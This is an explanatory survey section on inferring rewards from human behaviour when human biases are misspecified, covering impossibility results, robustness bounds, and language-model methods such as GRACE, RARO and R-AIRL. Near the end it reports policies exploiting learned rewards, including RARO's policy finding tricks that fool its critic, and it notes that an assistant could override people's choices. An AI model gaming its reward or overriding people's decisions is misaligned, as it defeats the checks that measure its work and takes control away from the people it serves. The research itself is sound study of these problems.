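Every method of inferring a reward assumes something about how well the person pursues it. IRL usually assumes that demonstrators make only random mistakes, and inverse reward design assumes the same about designers. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite losing sleep to work on it. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A learner that attributes the behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

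The harm from a wrong model of the demonstrator depends on how the inferred reward is used. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate someone from using it to find out what they want. For imitation, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it leads to the right behaviour. For example, a navigation system can use any reward that predicts taxi drivers' routes, but a city that wants to build roads the drivers would like needs to know why they choose those routes.

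### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

One remedy would be to infer the person's biases from the data together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the biases from the reward. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy and looks for a planner and reward function that together produce it.

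Suppose a commuter takes the train when it runs and the bus when it doesn't, and never walks. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for train, bus, walking | Train running | Train cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 2, 1, 0 | Train | Bus |
| Picks the lowest reward | −2, −1, 0 | Train | Bus |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed habit | 0, 0, 0 | Train | Bus |

If an assistant believed the first row, it would help the commuter catch the train. If it believed the second, it would try to make the commuter walk. If it believed the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

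In general, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the policy regardless. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already give the learner the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model is milder, since demonstrations from other environments can reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

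### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
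2. Anyone who has the policy can build a fitting pair with a few more instructions. One such pair is a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. The pair (−p, −R), an agent that pursues the opposite goal and always does the opposite of what would achieve it, is therefore about as simple as (p, R).

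The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which these operations have short programs. Someone could invent a language that gives the true pair a one-letter name, but they would already have to know the true pair.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still have very different prior probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of only 10 bits favours the shorter one by 1,024 to 1. However, the argument doesn't guarantee that the shorter explanation is the true one. Which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter might depend on whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

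Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is that the true pair must distinguish preference from bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy includes all these choices, but it doesn't show which part of each price is a mistake. The conjecture could be false if the brain contains separate parts for goals and planning, since the shortest description of the behaviour might then include both. Even then, the degenerate pairs would be nearly as simple as the true one.

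Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the degenerate pairs above, but not ones built by using one of those pairs in half the states and another in the rest. It also doesn't exclude (−p, −R), whose parts are about as complex as those of (p, R).

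### Extra assumptions and other evidence

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they can't have learned from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that the commuter hates trains.

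How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of their reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Her decision procedure would show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if we knew what each variable in it stands for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program.

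Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They tested how much it helps to also assume either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal. They modeled the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate the standard calculation of state values. Gradient descent can adjust the network to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a known planner.

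There were 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, and five had biases such as a short planning horizon, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations on random 14 × 14 grids. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
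|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to make random mistakes | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learned with the rewards, no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact optimal planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

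The learner without the near-optimal start earned almost no reward, even though it was the best at predicting actions. When the demonstrator was optimal, this learner predicted 72 percent of actions on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the learner that started near optimal. The impossibility result leads us to expect this failure, in which a model predicts a person's actions well but gets their goals wrong.

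For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues think this is because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and knowing that square is enough to score well. Learning the planner helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. On these, the network trained with known rewards scored about 99 percent, while the one based on an assumption of random mistakes scored about 76 percent.

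Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a demonstrator's biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate neural planner instead of an exact one. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scored 96 percent. With noisy demonstrators, its score fell to 48 percent, far below both successful learners.

### How much error each model tolerates

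An imperfect behavioural model can still be useful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identified exactly which errors the three standard models tolerate. They assumed unlimited data and asked when the learned reward is certain to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it is certain to rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the learner assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
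|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | If the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the right optimal policies | If the person fits the model, with any weight on entropy |

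A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the reward. The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three because it can identify the best action even if the person's mistakes don't follow its formula. If the train is a commuter's best option, the model can infer this whether the commuter takes it on 70 percent of days or 40, as long as they take it more often than any other option. The student with the planning fallacy doesn't meet this condition because they usually start too late.

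*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces these yes-or-no criteria with STARC distance, which measures how differently two rewards rank policies. For both noisy models, the learned reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if the person acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. A bias is therefore tolerable if it has the same effect as acting on a slightly different reward.

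### An error in the discount factor

Many biases don't meet that condition, and neither does a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 can have 1 point now or 1.5 points in five steps. The later prize is worth 0.9⁵ × 1.5 ≈ 0.89 to them now, so they take the point. A learner that doesn't know the size of the later prize infers that it must be worth less than 1/γ⁵:

| γ the learner assumes | Value now of 1 point in five steps | Later prize must be below |
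|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

With γ = 0.92, the true value of 1.5 is still possible. With γ = 0.99, the learner concludes that the later prize is worth less than about 1.05. Suppose the person can then get either prize with no delay, but the larger one requires effort that subtracts 0.2 points. The person would still want the larger prize, which is worth 1.3 points after the effort. The learner values it at less than about 0.85 and picks the smaller one.

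Noisy behaviour gives the learner an exact estimate of the later prize, which can be worse. With β = 1, the person takes the early prize about 53 percent of the time, because it is worth 0.11 points more to them. A Boltzmann learner that assumes γ = 0.99 solves 1 − 0.95x = 0.11 for the later prize x and gets x ≈ 0.93, so it wrongly infers that the later prize is the smaller one. This does no harm if the learner is only used to imitate the person, because planning with the wrong prize and the same wrong γ reproduces the person's choices.

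A small error in the discount factor γ has a larger effect on prizes that are further away. If the true γ is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, it undervalues a prize 50 steps away by about 40 percent, since (0.98/0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

### Why arbitrarily small errors can matter

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor γ would give a nearly correct reward. The 2024 paper proved that any error in γ, however small, can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which is typical of two unrelated rewards. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

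Because of potential shaping, even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Shaping adds points for entering a state and takes them away for leaving it. These can cancel at the γ the learner assumes but not at the person's real γ, and the more points are involved, the larger the difference left over. Potential shaping causes the same problem when a reward is moved to an environment with a different γ.

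The same result holds when the learner's model of the dynamics is wrong. For example, a learner that models a dry floor as slippery can infer a reward like reward B in the slippery-grid example. Such a reward explains why the person walks to the right under the learner's model, but penalises walking to the right on the real floor.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward. Suppose a person goes left 50.1 percent of the time, but the data happen to show 49.9 percent. The inferred preference changes from 0.004 points in favour of left to 0.004 points against it, and the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. This error matters little, though, because the person hardly cares which way they go. The distance is large because it measures loss relative to the range of possible returns, which is tiny here.

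As with transfer, these are worst cases, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may avoid them. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can also rule them out. For example, if only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But the restricted set must still include the true reward, and excluding extreme rewards doesn't prevent moderate errors like the one in the example with two prizes.

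### Informative mistakes

A person's biases can help the learner infer their reward function if the learner models those biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the equation that defines optimal values. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic person looks only a few steps ahead.

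One of their examples is a grid with two rewards and a hole in the ice. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person goes around the hole to the larger reward either way, so a learner can't infer the smaller reward's value from their behaviour. A myopic person who sees only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything. A learner that knows about the myopia can tell 0 from 1, but one that assumes random mistakes concludes that the smaller reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

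Chan and colleagues measured this effect in 20 random MDPs with 10 states each and 64 candidate rewards. With 30 steps of behaviour and a correct model, seven of the eight irrationalities had some setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

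They found the same pattern with a simulated driver who had to merge between two cars. There were four candidate rewards, so identifying the right one would give log 4 ≈ 1.386 units of information:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity of estimated to true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

A similarity of 1 means the estimated reward has the right proportions. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under every reward, while drivers who planned fewer steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed.

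When the learner assumed random mistakes instead of the real bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming random mistakes. So did confusing two kinds of myopia, a short horizon and heavy discounting. This is encouraging for building better models, although real people have many biases at once and nobody has a complete list of them.

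### Options the person didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

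Suppose, for example, that the robot thinks there are two equally likely kinds of shopper. The first values the cheap bag at 3 points and the flashy one at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If shoppers see both bags and β is 1, the first kind buys the flashy bag 12 percent of the time and the second kind buys it 88 percent of the time, so seeing that purchase makes the robot 88 percent sure that the shopper likes the packaging. If shoppers see only the flashy bag, both kinds buy it every time, so the purchase is no evidence of which kind the shopper is.

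Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes through four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal. The person chose the best route from one list, and the robot assumed a different list. The loss is the true reward the robot missed compared with a robot that knew the person's real list. Each row averages 24 trials:

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best route is on | Average loss |
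|---|---|---|
| Smaller, with no extra routes | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Larger, with nothing missing | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Some routes extra, some missing | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Larger, with nothing missing | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Some routes extra, some missing | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the error often didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, one with a loss of almost 25. In these cases, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot's list contained only better ones, so the robot inferred that the person wanted as much lava as possible.

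Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because a list that includes everything the person considered can't lead to this reversal. But a list that is too long can also cause mistakes, as it did for the peanut robot and in another of their experiments. In that experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and its loss was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check unlikely choices with the person, which would have helped in both cases.

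### Several poor demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, not a detailed model of their mistakes. If a commuter who takes the bus falls short by at most 1 point, the train can't be 3 points better than the bus. The method keeps all the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set and never removes the true reward.

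As in ordinary IRL, a constant reward fits any demonstrations, so the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy, such as one that acts at random.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a different portal and ignored the others. The score was how far the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method stayed at about 0.55. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignored any given portal, so a method that fits average behaviour learns that people avoid portals.

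They also trained a version on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the other four. On average, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call in 70 percent of comparisons. The maximum entropy version did so in 32 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

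The limits replace the behavioural model as the assumption about how rational people are. A limit can be so strict that it excludes the true reward, or so loose that it excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on held-out data. The demonstrators in these experiments also failed through ignorance, and each knew something the others didn't, so they could correct one another in a way that twenty people with the same planning fallacy wouldn't.

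### Whether to read preferences from behaviour

The argument for continuing is that useful inference doesn't need a perfect model. Chan and colleagues' approximate models of bias did much better than assuming that mistakes are random, and Shah and colleagues' learners did well when built on the assumption that people are roughly competent. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, designing algorithms to withstand wrong models, and combining IRL with other kinds of data. Other data help most when they don't share the same errors. For example, asking the shopper about peanuts would correct the robot at once, but asking the student how long the paper will take would only repeat the planning fallacy. Records of how long earlier papers took would expose it.

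Some objections apply even to a much better model of the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption. When economists infer "revealed preferences" from choices, a method Paul Samuelson introduced, they make such an assumption by treating the choices as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a workable approximation in many cases, but point out that people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

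People's own judgements aren't a firm standard either. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The values people report can also change with the order of the questions. So on at least some questions, a learner may have no fixed preference to find, however good its model of the demonstrator is.

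An accurate model would also create a problem, because an assistant that knows what a person wants, and knows that the person often chooses badly, can earn more reward by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework cannot express the value of deciding for oneself. A reward function that left this out would misrepresent what many people want.

It is also hard to test whether any of these methods works on real people. All the experiments in this section used simulated demonstrators, because their true rewards are known. Chan and colleagues point out that to check an inferred reward against a real person, researchers would first have to establish what that person wants. They would have to infer this from the person's choices or reports, using the same kind of assumption they were trying to test. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because researchers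 can compare the copied behaviour with the original.

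## Inferring rewards with language models and for them

A learned reward is easier to check when a person can read it. Many of the methods so far store the reward as a large set of numbers in a neural network, but a language model can write one as a short computer program. Language models can also train on a reward inferred from good answers, instead of copying the answers as they usually do.

### Rewards written as code

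Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used a language model to infer a reward program from demonstrations. Earlier systems also had language models write reward programs, but relied on a description of the task or on the true reward. GRACE (short for Generating Rewards As CodE) needs only an expert's trajectories and some negative examples, such as the trajectories of an agent that acts at random. It has four steps:

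1. The language model receives a sample of the expert's trajectories and writes a set of Python functions. Each function takes a state and returns a number.
2. GRACE scores each function by how well it separates the expert's states from the negative examples.
3. It picks functions to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model receives a function's code, some states that the function scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a new version. The best 20 functions survive.
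4. In some tasks, an agent then trains on the best function, and its trajectories become further negative examples.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 100 rounds. This evolutionary search replaces gradient descent, which can't adjust lines of code. The score, called fitness, is

fitness = E_expert[log D] + E_negative[log(1 − D)], with D = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)).

D is AIRL's discriminator, with the program's output r(s) in place of the learned function f. Suppose π is 0.25 everywhere and two programs both give the expert's states 2 points, but the first gives the negative states 0 points and the second gives them −4. Their fitness scores are −1.64 and −0.10. GRACE picks programs to revise with probability proportional to exp(fitness), so it would pick the second one 82 percent of the time.

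The paper's plots show a fitness of up to 1.0. According to the paper, this means every expert state scores above every negative one. But the fitness formula adds logarithms of probabilities, so its value can't exceed 0. The plots probably show accuracy instead.

Sapora and colleagues chose AIRL's loss to make the rewards transferable. The programs depend only on the state, which AIRL's guarantee also requires, but Sapora and colleagues didn't test them under deliberately changed dynamics.

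### Tests of GRACE

BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The state lists the type and colour of the object in each square. Sapora and colleagues used 20 tasks, three of which they invented so that they couldn't be in the language model's training data. Episodes end on success, so the researchers used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. In effect, GRACE learned from success examples here, as VICE does. Eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the programs to separate new expert states from negative ones perfectly.

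They then trained agents on the rewards with PPO. GAIL, the comparison method, received 2,000 demonstrations per task. Some of the success rates were:

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door at a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
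| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on all 20 tasks. It sometimes even beat the true reward, probably because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress.

The results on the new tasks are less encouraging. Agents mostly failed two of them even with the true reward, so those two give little information about GRACE. On the third, agents succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true one. The language model's familiarity with BabyAI may therefore explain some of the good results on the public tasks.

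MuJoCo, a physics simulator, provides a harder test because its states are lists of numbers such as joint angles. The table gives average returns over five runs, with GRACE using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Simulated body | True reward | GRACE | AIRL, 200 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2106 | 2028 | 2056 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2229 | 2108 | 1982 |
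| Ant | 6239 | 6085 | 4308 | 5521 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5921 | 6512 | 6521 |

GRACE did worse than both alternatives on the humanoid, whose state has the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about so many numbers. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model, so the method needs fewer demonstrations but more computation.

The third test used an Android phone's clock app. GRACE learned from 12 recordings of people setting a timer and 8 of each of two stopwatch tasks, with recordings from other apps as negative examples. An agent then trained on the learned rewards in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The paper gives the results only as training curves averaged over the three tasks.

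### What a person can check in the code

When the negative examples come from other apps, a reward could separate them from the positive examples just by recognising the clock app. This would be hard to rule out with a neural network, but we can read the timer program that GRACE wrote, and it does compare the time on the screen with the time requested. It gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, partial credit for correct digits and 100 points when the whole time is correct.

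Reading the program also reveals mistakes. It searches the instruction for digits and defaults to one minute if it finds none, so if the instruction spelled out "five minutes", the program would reward a one-minute timer. One of its rules for reading the screen ignores hours, so "6 hours 5 minutes 0 seconds" would count as five minutes. The program also gives the full 100 points before the timer has started. A programmer could fix each of these mistakes in a few lines.

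However, reading the code doesn't show whether the reward is what the demonstrator wanted. On the task with two doors, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. On the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example easily corrects such errors, but someone has to think of that example, just as Alice would have had to think of lava.

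Code is also a poor fit for some tasks. It is easy to write a program that checks a square's colour code, but much harder to write one that recognises a cat in a photograph. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the programs call image classifiers, but part of the reward function would then be unreadable again.

### Text generation as a Markov decision process

When the learner is itself a language model, the task is to write text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it in the terms of an MDP:

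| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Dynamics | Add the token to the end of the text |
| Discount factor | 1, or less to favour short answers |
| Reward | Missing |

If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". A robot has to act to find out what happens next, but a language model's next state is simply the existing text with the new word added. The learner can therefore practise without a simulator, and the maximum entropy formula needs no correction for random outcomes. This no longer holds when the model uses tools such as web search, because the results come from outside.

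But the restriction behind AIRL's transfer guarantee, that the reward depends only on the state, doesn't help here. The state is the text so far, which contains every token that led to it, so a state-only reward can still express any preference about actions.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

The standard way to learn from good answers is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to predict each token of an expert's answer from the prompt and the expert's previous tokens. Sun and van der Schaar give the usual warning that errors compound, but Foster and colleagues showed that the logarithmic loss, which fine-tuning uses, often avoids this.

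A more serious limitation is that expert answers often come without the reasoning behind them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out that many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Calculating how likely a model is to give the expert's answer would require adding up the probabilities of all these chains, which is impractical. With a reward for the answer, the model can try its own reasoning, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that leads to good answers. After training, the same reward can be used to pick the best of several answers.

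Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless prove in *Beyond Imitation* that fine-tuning is a special case of IRL when there is no discounting. If the expert follows the maximum entropy model, a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are the same advantage function that AIRL learns, so they are already a reward with potential shaping. Training on this reward with the usual entropy bonus would only reproduce the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, training favours short answers, because every token adds a negative number to the total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 10 tokens scores −2.2 and one of 20 tokens scores −4.5.

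Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning. If that probability was 0.7, the two answers score 1.3 and 2.7. This removes the bias towards short answers, but in this example the long answer now gets the higher reward. They tested the method on four models with 100,000 demonstrations and report that the models followed instructions consistently better than with fine-tuning.

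### A critic trained on expert answers

In their method, RARO, Cai and colleagues train a single language model both to answer questions and to judge answers. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it receives the policy's answer and the expert's in random order, reasons about them, and either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie.

The critic isn't told which answer is the expert's. It earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. On the maths tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 points and the policy 0.6, so the critic does best to choose an answer only when it assigns that answer more than a 55 percent chance of being the expert's.

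A critic that judged one answer at a time would have the same problem as GAIL's discriminator, which does no better than chance once the policy matches the expert. A critic that compares pairs of answers can instead label them a tie when they are equally good.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath has about 103,000 maths problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem was better than the original. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate for poetry:

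| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Best alternative without an answer checker | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

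On Countdown, the trained model learned to try combinations, check them and start again when they failed. Its accuracy rose to 61.3 percent when it could write up to 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7 percent regardless of the token limit.

The DeepMath comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because Cai and colleagues removed the dataset's worked solutions for every method, which left little to imitate. The expert's answer is also the correct one, so during training the critic could often distinguish it from the model's by comparing final answers. But the critic learned more than that, because it could also choose between two of the model's own answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers per problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent.

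### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier D to score the text token by token and uses AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). Unlike AIRL, it doesn't use the policy's probabilities to compute D.

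It also labels the data differently. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors added. The classifier therefore can't succeed just by recognising the expert's style.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on school maths (GSM8K), mixed exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). They scored either the last token only, every fifteenth token or every token. The accuracy on the first two datasets was:

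| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% |

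The gains on GSM8K were large. On the other two datasets they were at most 2.5 points, about the margin of error, and Llama did worse on both than it did with fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report the models' scores before training, so some of the gap on GSM8K could be because fine-tuning made the models worse, as it did for the largest model on DeepMath.

Much of the benefit also comes from comparing final answers. In a test with a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31 percent when the classifier only had to tell the expert's solutions from the model's, and 56 percent when solutions that matched the expert's answer also counted as positive. If the expert's answer is correct, checking for a match is the same as verifying correctness, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers.

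The token scores can help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In the best case, this fall was within seven tokens of the error 86 percent of the time, against 56 percent by chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, both of which the classifier had seen in training, so it might do worse on other kinds.

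### Rewards learned from comparisons

Most reward models for chat assistants learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good answer. The usual behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, and a lead of 1 point gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. A learner given a demonstration has to assume which other answers the expert could have given, whereas a comparison includes both options. Comparisons also provide information about worse answers, which demonstrations don't contain. RARO's critic compares pairs too, but no person judges them, because the method assumes that the expert's answer is at least as good as the other one.

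### Exploited rewards and new tasks

A language model can learn to exploit any of these rewards. Sun and van der Schaar describe a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that measured this by scoring answers with a second reward model not used in training. Optimising a policy more against the reward model used in training could widen the gap between the two scores.

RARO's policy learned tricks that made the critic misjudge its answers, and moved on to new ones as the critic learned to detect them. The critic then stopped detecting the old tricks, and the policy returned to them. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's training examples from earlier answers. Without these earlier answers, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie. Accuracy for the smallest model on DeepMath fell from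 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as with fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards swung even with the earlier answers included, and the critic could prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

In some R-AIRL runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy didn't. The worst result was 38.4 percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a score for every token. But when the same reward was used to pick the best of 16 answers from that model, accuracy rose to 55.7 percent. A reward can be accurate enough to rank a few answers and still fail when a policy trains on it for hundreds of steps, as with the robot reward models.

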